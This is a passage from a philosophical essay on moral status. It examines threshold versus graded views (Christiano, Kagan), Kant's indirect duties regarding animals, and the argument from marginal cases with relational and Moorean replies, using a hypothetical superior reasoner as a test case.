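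The graded option is milder than it sounds. Christiano holds that living well consists in understanding, enjoying and bringing about things that are really good, such as beauty and justice, so someone with greater rational capacity can live better. He describes a principle that would allow one adult to have a better life than another for this reason, but not because she was stronger, better looking or born to richer parents. The principle gives everyone an equal opportunity to use whatever rational capacity they have, and allows the results to differ.

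Christiano tests the graded view with two people listening to a Beethoven string quartet. They have the same education and love the music equally, but one hears much more in it because of her greater rational capacity. If the difference were one of status, there would be nothing to regret. But if a drug could deepen the other listener's experience, many of us would think we should give it to him, and perhaps that it would be unfair not to. On the graded view, the drug would also raise his status, which is odd, because status determines how we should respond to a being, and we have no reason to increase it. It seems more natural to say that he lacks a talent and that fairness calls for a remedy.

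The talent option has problems too. If we could transfer some capacity from the better listener to the other, it seems we should do so for the sake of equality. Christiano resists this, partly because the transfer would take away part of who the better listener is, and partly because her capacity itself seems to deserve respect.

Christiano also has to explain why extra capacity matters so much up to the threshold and so much less above it. He answers that giving a chimpanzee human reason would replace it with a new kind of being, whereas the improved listener would remain the same kind of being. We can therefore owe the improvement to the listener but not to the chimpanzee. He admits that this depends on a difficult theory of what makes something the kind of being it is. He leans towards the talent option but does not claim to have settled the matter.

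Christiano's answer has an awkward consequence when applied to superior reasoners. If adult A could go from 60 to 6,000 and remain the same kind of being, then a superior reasoner is like an extremely gifted person, with no higher status than ours and perhaps a duty to help us catch up. If the change would make her a new kind of being, his reason for drawing a line between chimpanzees and humans would also be a reason to draw one between humans and the superior reasoner.

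### The case for degrees

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that moral status comes in degrees. He argues against unitarianism, the view that every being with moral standing has the same status, so that a given pain counts equally whoever feels it. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book, he reasons that the features that give beings standing come in degrees, and that we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more unless there is some special explanation to the contrary.

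Unitarians can agree that we should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because the person usually has much more to lose. Kagan thinks we should favour the person even when the same amount of well-being is at stake for both. One formula that Kagan discusses multiplies a being's well-being by its status (Sebo's 2021 review, *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*). With the proportional figures in the table, a benefit to adult A would count thirty times as much as an equal benefit to the dog.

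Kagan also argues from fairness. If we should give priority to the worse off, and animals count as much as people but generally have poorer lives, then we would have to devote most of our efforts to animals. He finds this unacceptable and concludes that animals have weaker claims to a fair share.

Rights can vary with status as well. One of Kagan's examples is a castaway who has to kill fish to survive. If a fish had the same right to life as a person, killing it would be as wrong as killing another castaway for food. Many philosophers think that a right gives way when enough is at stake. Kagan argues that less has to be at stake when the right belongs to a being of lower status, so fish can have a right to life even if the castaway may kill them.

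He considers several formulas for this without settling on one, but a simple proportional rule shows what grading can lead to. Suppose that a gain of 300 units of well-being to people like adult A would justify killing one of them. A gain of 10 would then justify killing the dog, and a gain of 30,000 would justify killing the superior reasoner. If the superior reasoner's well-being also counts a hundred times as much as adult A's, a gain of just 3 units to the superior reasoner would justify killing adult A. A milder formula would give a less alarming result, but any formula that grades both well-being and rights gives adult A weaker rights than the superior reasoner and gives the superior reasoner's gains more weight against those rights.

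Kagan accepts that superior beings would have a higher status than ours, which he calls humbling but not unacceptable. According to Sebo, Kagan's reason is that such beings would still have strong duties to us. He is more troubled by the idea that one adult might have a higher status than another. One reply is that the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. This reply won't satisfy many people, because it still implies that some of us count for slightly less than others.

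Kagan's fuller reply is what he calls practical realism, the view that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. People could not reliably apply a system with hundreds of levels of status, so the best rules would have only a few, perhaps half a dozen, and all ordinary adults would share one. We would normally assign animals to levels by species, with exceptions for clear cases, such as a golden retriever that began discussing its plans for next summer. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, describes the result as a step function, in which status is constant within each category and jumps between categories.

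Kagan has a good answer to the suspicion that philosophers draw their line wherever it suits humans. He agrees that it would be strange if small differences in capacity mattered everywhere except among humans. On his view, minor differences among fish do not matter either.

But practical realism makes human equality depend on the limits of whoever applies the rules. A superior reasoner might be able to measure our capacities quickly and accurately and keep track of thousands of levels. The best rules for such an agent could well put adults A and B on different levels. Practical realism therefore gives us a reason to treat one another as equals, but a superior reasoner would not have to share it.

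Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the view. Sebo objects that Kagan relies on intuitions about simple cases, such as a conflict between a person and a fish, when we are likely to underestimate what animals can do and have an interest in ranking them low. Elmore replies that a widespread bias does not show that Kagan has failed to correct for it, and that animal ethicists may have their own biases. Sebo's objection weakens the arguments from cases, but it has less force against the abstract argument from degrees, which does not depend on such intuitions.

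Sebo himself holds that all beings with standing have it equally. In the example, this is like lowering the threshold to 1, which would make the dog, the child, both adults and the superior reasoner equals. This would protect us from being outranked, but only if we stop ranking ourselves above dogs. The protection would also no longer come from rational nature.

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reject Kagan's claim that agency gives a being standing even if it feels nothing. Kagan would grant standing to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whether or not it is sentient. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that if desires are only dispositions to behave in certain ways, a thermostat has a simple desire too. Kagan told them that he could require more complex representations than a thermostat has, but they doubt that he can draw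 that line in a principled way. This is close to the problem that Arneson raises for Rawls, so even a defender of degrees may need a threshold somewhere. If only sentient beings have standing, as Brouwer and van der Deijl hold, a superior reasoner that felt nothing would have no status.

### What Kant's texts support

Much of what Kant says fits a threshold better, though he does not discuss a scale like the one in the table. He recognises only persons and things, and he says that what has dignity has no equivalent and that nobody can root out the predisposition to personality. In his 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history, he describes humans as the equals of all rational beings, whatever their rank. He says in the *Groundwork* that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing, which counts against giving adult B extra moral worth for getting more done.

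Kant believed that human reason develops over history and that his own age was morally better than earlier ones. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, argues that this does not give earlier generations a lower status, even if later ones are more capable of acting morally. On Kant's account, reason and the moral law stay the same while people get better at using reason. Even the earliest humans understood dimly, he thought, that they ought to treat one another as ends.

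Kant thinks that each generation passes this progress on through education and institutions, not through biology. Everyone has to start learning from the beginning, so people of all periods are born with the same predispositions. Kleingeld points out that this commits Kant to blaming earlier generations for behaving worse, since he holds that they were free to do better. He could blame them only if he regarded them as full moral agents.

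If the scores of 60 and 90 measure how far education has developed two people's reason, Kant has a good answer to Arneson, because he holds that their status depends on the capacity they were born with and that this capacity is equal. If the scores measure inborn capacity, he has no answer, because he denies that people differ in this way. Kleingeld writes that if people were not equally capable of acting morally, they could not all have equal moral standing. A threshold view denies this.

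Kant's remarks about women show the risk of basing equality on equal capacity. He thought women's moral predisposition never fully develops, and he used this to justify keeping them under permanent guardianship. Kleingeld calls this a flagrant contradiction of Kant's general theory of human beings.

Kant's reason for thinking that people are born equal in this respect is also out of date. He believed that God gave each species its essential predispositions at the creation and that its members inherit them unchanged. A modern Kantian who rejects this biology and accepts that people may differ in their inborn moral capacity needs a threshold to keep them equal. They must therefore answer Arneson's challenge without relying on Kant.

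## Kant's duties with regard to animals

A threshold determines who counts as a person, but not how persons should treat everyone else. Kant classes every natural being without reason as a thing, yet he condemned cruelty to animals and thought that people should look after old horses and dogs that had served them. He held that we owe this to ourselves, not to the animals.

### Duties to a being and duties with regard to it

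In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442), Kant says that a duty to someone is "moral constraint by that subject's will". Korsgaard explains this with a promise in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* (2012). If Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, she gives him the right to decide whether she goes, so only he can release her. A dog cannot hold Anna to anything or release her from it. On Kant's view, she therefore has no duties to the dog, because only beings who make moral laws together can bind one another.

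For Kant, we can have duties to a being only if it is a person and we can meet it in experience. Humans are the only beings he knows of that meet both conditions. Animals, plants and minerals are not persons, and we have no experience of God or angels. He therefore thinks we have no duties to God either, and that having a religion is a duty to ourselves. A superior reasoner that was a person and lived among us would meet both conditions, so Kant limits our duties to humans because of whom we have met, not because our species is privileged.

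According to Kant, owners who feel that they owe their dogs something are mistaking a duty with regard to the dog for a duty to it, a confusion he calls an amphiboly. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, compares duties with regard to animals to a babysitter's duty to look after a child, which she owes to the parents. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the babysitter chose her duty and the child can grow up to be a person. But it does show how we can owe one being a duty to take care of another, which is called an indirect duty.

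### What Kant forbids and permits

Kant explains at 6:443 that we have the duty because cruelty dulls our sympathy with the suffering of animals, and so weakens and gradually destroys a natural disposition that helps us treat other people morally. Just before this, he makes a similar point about destroying beautiful crystals and plants for no reason. Someone who enjoys a crystal likes it without wanting to use it for anything, which Kant considers good preparation for morality. But he thinks cruelty to animals conflicts much more deeply with our duty to ourselves.

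Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive only in students' notes, contain a longer version of the argument. He argues that a dog's faithful service is analogous to human merit, so its master should keep it until it dies. A master who shoots the dog because it can no longer work damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people, though he violates no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge". Kant cites William Hogarth's engravings of 1751, in which a boy who torments animals grows up to be a murderer. He also praises the philosopher Leibniz for carefully putting a worm back on its tree after studying it.

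In the lectures Kant calls these duties indirect duties to humanity, but in the book he calls them duties to oneself. Timmermann suspects that the students got this wrong and that Kant meant duties to oneself all along. The difference matters because a duty to humanity seems to depend on how we later treat other people, and a duty to oneself might not.

Korsgaard calls Kant's practical views rather advanced for his day. The main ones are these:

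| Treatment | Kant's view |
|---|---|
| Killing animals | We may do it if it is quick and painless |
| Making them work | We may do it, but not beyond their strength |
| Painful experiments | Wrong if they serve mere speculation or if another method would do |
| Cruelty for sport | Always wrong |
| Getting rid of an old horse or dog | Wrong; we should treat it like a member of the household |

In his lectures, Kant is more permissive about experiments on living animals. He says the experimenters act cruelly but can justify it, because their aim is praiseworthy and animals are instruments for human use.

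### Whether cruelty to animals spreads

Allen Wood and Onora O'Neill debated these duties in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998). Wood supposes that, through some quirk of human psychology, torturing animals made us kinder to people, perhaps by using up our aggression. Kant's argument would then seem to imply that we have a duty to torture puppies and kittens.

Timmermann thinks Kant is right about how people actually are, since those who mistreat animals are more likely to mistreat people. But this could be because callous people are callous to animals and people alike, in which case cruelty to animals would be a symptom of their callousness and not a cause of it. There would also be exceptions, such as a farmer who beats his pigs but is always gentle with his family and neighbours. If beating the pigs has no effect on his sympathy for people, Kant's argument gives him no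 reason to stop.

Kant says that butchers and doctors in England may not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them. This example is a problem for his argument against cruelty to animals. A butcher might only kill animals quickly, which Kant permits. If this hardens him, Kant has the same reason to condemn it as to condemn cruelty. If it does not, the example is no evidence that harming animals hardens people.

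The argument also barely covers suffering that we cause but never see. A shopper who buys cheap eggs from hens in tiny cages does not watch them suffer, so her sympathy may remain intact. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, argues that a human-centred theory like Kant's can still provide a basis for protecting animals, and others have claimed that the protection is strong. Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, objects that Kant demands too little. The shopper example supports Müller, because preserving our sympathy does not necessarily protect the hens.

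### Whether Kant gives the wrong reason

On Kant's account, the pain of a tortured dog matters only because of its effect on the torturer. Most people would say instead that the torture is wrong because of what it does to the dog. Timmermann compares treating animals decently to repaying a debt by cheque. Someone who has no other way to repay has to write a cheque, but writing cheques isn't good in itself, and if she also has cash, she can use that instead. Similarly, he says, nothing about an animal makes it good, on Kant's view, to treat it decently, which is only a means of looking after one's own moral health.

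Kant's argument also seems to condemn a man's hundredth act of cruelty less than his first, which is odd because both victims suffer equally. The first act may do great damage to his sympathy, but after torturing dogs for years he may have very little sympathy left to damage.

A Kantian can reply that the basis of a duty is different from the thoughts of someone who fulfils it. Kant wants the master to feel for his old dog, not to worry about his own character while caring for it. This makes the good person much more likeable, but it does not change Kant's explanation of why cruelty is wrong.

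It also raises the question of whether this good person's attitude makes sense. When we sympathise with an injured dog, we seem to have a reason to relieve its pain for the dog's sake. If Kant is right, we have no such reason, so he seems to be advising us to cultivate a mistake. He does not contradict himself, however, because he describes sympathy with animals as a natural disposition that is useful for morality, not as a way of perceiving what we owe them. A feeling can be useful without being accurate. People cry over characters in novels, and perhaps pay more attention to real people as a result, without believing that the characters exist.

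Still, the comparison with novels is awkward for Kant, because a reader who gets too upset can remind herself that nobody is really in pain, while the owner of a suffering dog cannot. Müller adds that Kant wanted moral philosophy to strengthen people's trust in their ordinary moral feelings, but he has to tell dog owners that they are confused when they feel they owe something to their dogs.

### Cruelty as a failure of self-respect

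Kant's defenders can avoid some of these problems by not treating his argument as a prediction. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) interprets the passage on animals through Kant's perfect duties to oneself, strict prohibitions he bases on human dignity. The passage comes straight after his discussion of these duties, which forbid lying, miserliness and grovelling. Kant thinks a lie is wrong even if it harms nobody, because the liar violates the dignity of humanity in his own person. Timmermann similarly suggests that the decent treatment of animals could work like truthfulness, which Kant considers primarily a duty to oneself even though we usually need another person to be truthful to.

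On this reading, the farmer degrades himself by beating his pigs, however kind he is to his neighbours. The reading also answers Wood's objection about puppies and kittens, since torturing them would be degrading even if it made us kinder afterwards. *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry from the German bioethics centre DRZE, likewise suggests that Kant's position goes beyond the claim that people who are cruel to animals endanger other people.

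Others have developed related ideas that don't rely on predictions. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) points out that we deal with dogs using the same habits and skills that we use with people. If someone thinks a dog's loyalty is worthless, we may wonder how much he values loyalty in his friends. *Contractualism and Character* defends the more general claim that some actions are seriously wrong simply because of what they reveal about the person who does them.

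The self-respect reading is an improvement, but it does not fit everything Kant wrote. He says that cruelty is contrary to duty *because* it dulls our sympathy, and whether it does so is a question of fact. A defender could say that the dulling is bad in itself, whatever the person does later. This would deal with the case of the farmer only if beating pigs dulled his sympathy.

It is also hard to explain why cruelty is degrading if the animal's suffering does not matter in itself. Breaking a plate in anger may be childish, but it is not cruel. Kant could say that a dog is more like a photograph of a friend than a plate. Slashing the photograph shows hostility to the friend, although the photograph has no claims of its own, and kicking a dog might similarly show contempt for humanity because dogs resemble us. But the photograph only depicts someone, whereas the dog suffers. It seems much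 more natural to say that cruelty reveals bad character because the cruel person ignores something that matters.

Kant's view also raises a problem for laws against cruelty to animals. Timmermann asks whether the state may interfere if our duties involving animals are duties to ourselves. As Korsgaard explains, Kant thinks the state may use force only to protect people's freedom from one another. If cruelty is wrong only because it degrades the cruel person, it is hard to see how Kant could justify a law against it. Such a law might protect others if cruelty to animals leads to violence against people, and according to DRZE, early animal protection laws rested on the claim that it does.

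### Wood's fragments of reason

Wood rejects Kant's argument for duties with regard to animals but defends his theory and most of his practical conclusions. He accepts that only rational nature has absolute value, a view he calls logocentrism. He rejects the assumption that we can respect rational nature only by respecting it in a person, which he calls the personification principle. Kant builds this assumption into the Formula of Humanity, which mentions only humanity in a person. Wood would drop the reference to persons, leaving the requirement always to treat humanity as an end.

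Garthoff writes in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect* that many animals have desires and preferences, and suffer pain and frustration when these go unsatisfied. Wood calls such capacities recognisable fragments of rationality and part of its "infrastructure", because reason as we know it works on desires and preferences. He thinks that treating these capacities with contempt in a dog would show contempt for reason itself. Similarly, a lover of Greek poetry might refuse to burn a scrap of papyrus with half a line by Sappho on it.

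For Wood, dogs count because of capacities they actually have, not because of what cruelty does to us. His approach may also cover newborns and adults with profound impairments, since they too have desires and feel pain. But he does not say that we owe duties *to* any of these beings. He keeps Kant's distinction between duties to persons and duties with regard to animals, but drops Kant's assumption that every duty is a duty to some person. On his view, a duty with regard to a dog need not be a duty to anyone.

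Garthoff doubts that valuing reason commits us to valuing its preconditions wherever they occur. We may value the bridges on a motorway network because they help people travel efficiently, but this gives us no reason to value a bridge that no road connects to the network. Likewise, the capacity for desire may be valuable in a human adult because it supports her reason, but a dog's desires don't support a capacity for reason. Human reason may also require a body, but Garthoff points out that we don't conclude from this that the bodies of mountains, trees or stuffed animals are valuable.

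Wood denies that this objection works, though Garthoff finds the details of his reply unclear. Part of the difficulty is that a fragment of reason differs from a precondition for it. The bridge example is a good objection to valuing preconditions for their own sake, but a fragment might be valuable because it already has some of what makes reason valuable. Still, a part does not always have a share of the whole's value, since half a bridge does not carry half the traffic. If what matters about reason is the ability to question one's own inclinations, as Korsgaard thinks, it is hard to see how having inclinations could be a small amount of that ability. The objection is weakest for newborns, whose desires will normally come to support reason, and strongest for the dog and the adult who will never develop reason.

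Timmermann objects that respect for reason need not extend to desire and pain. Kant thought that God and angels could be rational without our animal needs. If so, reason happens to depend on desire and pain in creatures like us, but they are not essential preconditions of reason itself.

Garthoff also worries that Wood stays too close to Kant, because on Wood's view animals still matter only because of how their capacities relate to reason, which they lack. Garthoff proposes that consciousness gives a being moral standing in its own right, and that rational beings have a higher status. His proposal avoids the bridge problem, but it gives up the claim that reason is the only basic source of value, which Wood wanted to keep.

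### O'Neill's defence of indirect duties

In her reply to Wood, O'Neill is more cautious about extending Kant's theory. She agrees that Kant starts with human beings, because only rational beings can have obligations. It does not follow that rational beings can have obligations only *to* rational beings. But she thinks Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational beings cannot easily be extended to show that all animals have unconditional value, or rights.

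O'Neill also denies that Kant regards animals as mere items for use. His indirect duties provide for their welfare but do not give them rights. We can have similar duties with regard to species, habitats and biodiversity, which would be hard to include in a theory based only on the claims of individuals. In *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism* (1997), she holds that reasoning from obligations can give us fairly strong but incomplete reasons to protect nature, including individual animals.

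Timmermann objects to O'Neill's description of indirect duties as real duties that bind everyone who can have duties. He thinks they are duties only in a manner of speaking, because we would have no duty to treat animals well if treating them badly did us no moral harm. Both are partly right. A debtor who can repay a debt only by writing a cheque really does have to write one, and someone who can preserve his sympathy only by being kind to animals has to be kind to them. But the requirement disappears when the circumstances change. O'Neill's point about habitats also shows that we can have indirect duties to protect things that cannot be wronged, such as marshes.

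### In the animal's position

If a powerful being treated others as Kant thinks we should treat animals, it could put them to work, within limits, and kill them quickly and painlessly. It should not torment them for fun, and it should care for those that had served it well. But they would have no right to any of these protections. They would also do best if their suffering resembled its own, just as a dog's whimpering moves us more readily than the silent gasping of a fish.

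Kant would not say that a superior reasoner has only indirect duties regarding humans, because we are persons and can place other persons under obligations. But if a superior reasoner thought our powers of reflection too weak to count, indirect duties would give us little protection. Kant's argument for them relies on the connection between human sympathy for animals and human sympathy for people. A superior reasoner might feel no sympathy that cruelty could dull, or might keep its feelings about its equals entirely separate from its feelings about us.

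Wood's revision would protect us better, since the superior reasoner would have to respect our limited reason as a fragment of its own, whatever its psychology. But we might still not be inviolable, because Wood defends most of Kant's conclusions about animals, one of which is that we may kill them if we do it quickly and painlessly.

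## The argument from marginal cases

Kant allows only indirect duties regarding dogs, because a dog cannot bind anyone by its will. A newborn cannot do this either, and neither can an adult with a profound impairment from birth. But hardly anyone thinks that the duty not to kill a newborn is merely a duty to ourselves. The argument from marginal cases presses this point against every theory that bases full moral status on reason or a similar capacity:

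1. Some humans lack the capacities on which the theory bases full moral status.
2. Those humans have full moral status.
3. So a being can have full moral status without those capacities.
4. Some animals have capacities similar to those of the humans in premise 1.
5. Beings with similar capacities have the same moral status.
6. So those animals have full moral status too.

Premises 1 and 2 entail step 3, which is not about animals. The conclusion about animals also depends on premise 5, which is much easier to doubt because something other than capacities might give the humans a status that the animals lack. If nothing does, we have wrongly excluded the animals.

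Premise 2 is hard to give up. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, considers killing one healthy individual for its organs in order to save several others. Many of us would accept this if the individuals were all rabbits, but we would not accept it if they were all humans with severe cognitive impairments.

The philosopher Jan Narveson named the argument, but many people dislike the word "marginal". It suggests that ordinary adults are the standard case and that everyone else needs a special argument to be included. It is also an odd word for infancy, which we all go through. *The argument from species overlap*, by the organisation Animal Ethics, uses a different name and extends the argument to relationships, since some humans lack special relationships with others just as some lack intellectual capacities.

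### Raising animals or lowering humans

Without premise 2, the argument shows only that we are inconsistent. Tanner (2011) writes in *The Argument from Marginal Cases* that either the humans in question and animals both count morally or neither do. In medical research, for example, scientists perform painful and often lethal experiments on primates. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representatives consent. This holds even if she understands no more about the research than the primate does. We could remove the inconsistency by protecting the primate or by experimenting on the person, and only premise 2 rules out experimenting on the person.

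Jeff McMahan thinks that animals have a higher moral status than we have supposed and that severely impaired humans have a lower one, though he wants our view of animals to change more. He would not simply raise animals to the level that we now give all humans, because those humans include infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain and can never be conscious. If it is seriously wrong to kill such an infant, and only capacities matter, it must also be seriously wrong to kill an animal that can never be conscious, which he finds unacceptable.

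Peter Singer, a utilitarian, uses the argument to defend the equal consideration of interests. He asks why a researcher is willing to hurt a monkey but not a human with the same mental abilities. This raises the status of animals with respect to pain. But Singer thinks the wrongness of killing depends partly on whether the victim is aware of having a future, so he gives newborns weaker protection against being killed than most people do.

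Tom Regan's version is about rights, and it raises the status of animals without lowering that of any human. Kazez (2010), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, illustrates an argument of this kind with four characters: Norm, an ordinary human; Cog, a cognitively impaired human; Chimp, whose capacities match Cog's; and Mouse. If Norm and Cog have the same inherent value despite their very different abilities, it seems Chimp must have it too, and perhaps even Mouse. Regan bases inherent value on being the subject of a life, with desires, memories and a welfare. This is still a capacity view, but its threshold is much lower than Kant's.

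Narveson, who named the argument, rejects it. He sees morality as an agreement among self-interested people, who would protect infants and impaired humans because they love their own children and may one day lose their own abilities. On this view, those humans get protection without full status in their own right, so premise 2 is strictly false.

### Underestimated capacities

Disability scholars dispute that premise 1 accurately describes real people. Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cerebral palsy, and cannot speak. Some philosophers have described people like her as unresponsive. *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status* (Martinič 2025) quotes Kittay's reply that Sesha is "enormously responsive", has deep relationships with her family and carers, and tends to be shy with strangers. According to the Stanford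 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relatives and professionals report that the more time they spend with people who at first seemed unable to communicate, the more they notice about those people's wishes and moods.

These are good reasons to distrust confident claims about what a particular person cannot do. But a Kantian asks whether someone can question her own motives or recognise a moral demand, and Sesha could be affectionate and responsive without being able to do either. Kittay herself says it is not at all clear that people like Sesha can ever be moral agents. In any case, premise 1 is true of newborns.

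Kittay also rejects the comparison with animals in premise 4. Sesha understands little of some things but is remarkably sensitive to music and to other people, and Kittay thinks this unevenness is unlike anything in a dog. She calls Sesha's actions "humanly imperfect, not canine perfect". Martinič objects that there is no single human way of listening to music, since a conductor and a casual listener hear the same symphony very differently. A more basic problem is that steps 1 to 3 do not depend on Sesha resembling a dog. If a theory gives full status only to beings with practical reason, and neither Sesha nor the dog has it, then neither has full status, however much they differ in other ways.

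Still, the comparison is hurtful, and some critics call it unnecessary. Newborns would be enough to establish step 3. Philosophers bring in profoundly impaired adults mainly because someone might say that newborns count morally because of what they will become.

### Standing from relationships

Kittay's *Equality, Dignity and Disability* describes a carer wheeling Sesha, then in her early thirties, from the bathroom to her bedroom in a towel. The director of the home thought this offended Sesha's dignity, because male residents and staff might see her, and moved her to a more private room. Kittay asks what the director was protecting if Sesha was incapable of embarrassment. She answers that dignity comes from relationships of care, not from the ability to choose. On her view, each of us is "some mother's child" because somebody took responsibility for us when we were helpless, and in doing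 so recognised our worth and conferred it on us. The "mother" may be a man and need not be a relative.

This seems to leave out an abandoned infant. Kittay replies that every infant who survives has had some care. She says that an infant left to die, whom nobody in the community would have been willing to look after, does not yet have equal dignity, though it may share in the dignity of humanity as a group. She treats abandonment in our own society differently, since many people here would take the child in. But the child's dignity still seems to depend on other people's willingness to help. If everyone in a village stopped caring about a baby, we would think they were all wronging it, not that it had lost its claim on them.

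Kittay's view has difficulty excluding a loved dog. She keeps pets out of the community of moral equals by comparing the human species to a family. But Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, points out that some people treat their pets as members of the family, nursing them when they are ill and mourning them when they die. Häyry concludes that relationships alone do not support Kittay's view, which relies on a prior conviction that all humans must be included and all animals excluded. Martinič, by contrast, would include animals.

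Kittay believes that animals have a dignity suited to their own forms of life, neither greater nor less than ours. Respecting a tiger, for example, may mean giving it room to hunt. But a wild tiger does not get its dignity from human care. If dignity can have another source, the abandoned infant may have it from that source too, and Kittay would not need to say that the infant's dignity depends on being cared for.

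Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) avoid this difficulty by basing a baby's higher status on its ability to take part in a relationship in which someone rears it as a person. They think such a relationship changes what the baby is doing. Suppose a father rolls a ball to his daughter and she pushes it back. Because he is teaching her to take turns, her push can be an incomplete form of cooperation. A dog may return a ball more skilfully, but even a loved dog lacks the higher status because nobody can rear it to be a person. A baby needs only the ability to take part in such a relationship, so an abandoned baby also has the higher status.

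This is the best of the relational answers, but it does not cover everyone. The baby must be able to imitate the activities of persons, at least in a rudimentary way, which may leave out the very youngest. Tannenbaum and Jaworska try to extend their account to people with severe impairments, but it still excludes adults with the most serious impairments, who never gain this ability. And since the account depends on what the baby can learn to do, it is close to an appeal to potential.

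Vehmas and Curtis hold in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* that most people with profound disabilities are persons, and that the others count morally because of their special relations to persons. They have since conceded that a view of this kind does not account for a profoundly disabled human who lives outside the human community.

### Courtesy and caution

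We could instead treat some humans as having full status without claiming that they have it. Suppose that parents owe their profoundly disabled daughter everything they would owe any other child. Strangers might then have to treat her well out of respect for her parents. McMahan seems to accept something like this. But this reason would not protect an infant whose parents have abandoned it, and strangers would have a similar reason to respect an owner's bond with a dog. The proposal also closely resembles Kant's indirect duties, because the daughter's protection depends on what strangers owe her parents.

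T. M. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could speak for someone who cannot object to how others treat her. An abandoned infant could have a trustee, but so could a dog, as Scanlon seems to allow. Trusteeship is therefore a way of respecting a being's status and cannot explain why an infant's status is higher than a dog's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a presumption, even one that no evidence could overturn, that every human has full moral status. We often underestimate people with cognitive disabilities, and wrongly denying someone's status would be terrible for her. Talking to people as if they could respond also helps some of them learn to do so. This last point is a good reason to include an abandoned infant, who will normally respond to such treatment. It applies less strongly to a dog, because humans' similar bodies and expressions make it easier for us to get through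 to each other.

Caution is a good policy for doctors and courts, but accurate tests would weaken the case for it. According to the encyclopedia, excluding some people would then seem to be moral progress. Even the more optimistic version of the argument probably doesn't cover an infant with anencephaly.

### The Moorean reply

Curtis and Vehmas (2016), in *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, admit that they have no fully satisfying theory of why profoundly disabled humans have full status, but they deny that they need one. G. E. Moore claimed to prove that external things exist by holding up his hands. On one interpretation, his point was that we are more certain that we know we have hands than we are of any premise in an argument for scepticism, so we may reject the argument without finding the mistake. Similarly, Curtis and Vehmas are more certain that all humans have an equal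 status, higher than that of any animal, than they are that status depends only on a being's own properties. To show how deep the belief in equal human status goes, they imagine human steaks at a meat counter. They say we would be appalled whether the meat came from an ordinary adult, a newborn or a profoundly disabled person.

This reply covers an abandoned infant, and it excludes a loved dog because the belief it defends includes the view that animals rank lower. In *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, their rejoinder to Roberts, Curtis and Vehmas stress that the reply only defends a belief they already have and adds no evidence for it. Roberts objects that someone could defend a belief in ghosts the same way. Curtis and Vehmas answer that psychology and optics can undermine a belief in ghosts, whereas opponents of their own belief rely on philosophical theory.

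They make a similar reply about slavery, which people once defended with equal confidence. They say this confidence rested on factual mistakes, such as the belief that black people were less intelligent. But slavery would have been wrong even if that belief had been true. A slave owner who learned the facts and remained just as confident would still have been mistaken, and it is hard to see how the Moorean strategy could show this. A superior reasoner might be just as certain that it outranked us.

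The belief that Curtis and Vehmas defend also combines the claim that all humans have equal status with the claim that they rank above all animals. The supermarket example strongly supports including disabled people, which is just premise 2, but it gives less support to ranking every animal below them. Curtis and Vehmas themselves say that most people might learn to live with the idea that higher primates are our equals. Regan could agree with them about disabled humans and use that certainty to argue for animals.

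### The choice for a Kantian

The argument does not threaten Kant's claim that every rational being is an end in itself. It shows that the following four claims cannot all be true:

- Only rational beings are ends in themselves.
- A being is rational only if it has already developed the capacity to act on moral reasons.
- Every human being is an end in itself.
- Some human beings have not developed that capacity.

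Because of newborns, the last claim is almost impossible to deny, so a Kantian has to give up one of the others.

Gutmann (2020), in *Dignidade e autonomia*, argues that Kant's premises rule out the claim that every human being has dignity. On his reading, dignity is all or nothing and belongs only to those who can now govern themselves by moral principles, which some humans cannot do. This view is consistent, but it leaves a newborn with the same kind of indirect protection as a dog. According to the Blog of the APA's *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017), Kittay objects to any moral view that leaves her daughter out, even if the view does not lead to discrimination against her.

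A Kantian who gives up the claim that only rational beings are ends in themselves can include every human on some other ground. But then a dog's lack of reason is not enough to exclude it, because newborns have not developed reason either. Dogs might still be excluded because the other ground does not apply to them, but the Kantian has to say what that ground is.

The remaining option is to drop the requirement that the capacity be developed, as Korsgaard does for infants. To include all humans but exclude dogs, a Kantian must then explain in what sense an adult who will never reason has a rational nature and a dog does not.

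## Potential, species nature and the whole life as grounds of standing

There are several natural ways to explain why a newborn should count as a rational being. She will learn to reason. She is human, and humans reason. She has the genes for it. Or perhaps we should respect the person who lives the whole life, and the newborn is that person in her first week. A healthy newborn fits all these descriptions, so people often run them together, but they support four different claims about who has full moral status:

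- The potential claim: a being has it if it will become rational in the normal course of its development.
- The kind claim: a being has it if it belongs to a rational kind.
- The genetic claim: a being has it if its body contains the genetic basis of reason.
- The whole-life claim: the subject of a whole life has it, so a being that is rational at one stage of its life has it at every stage.

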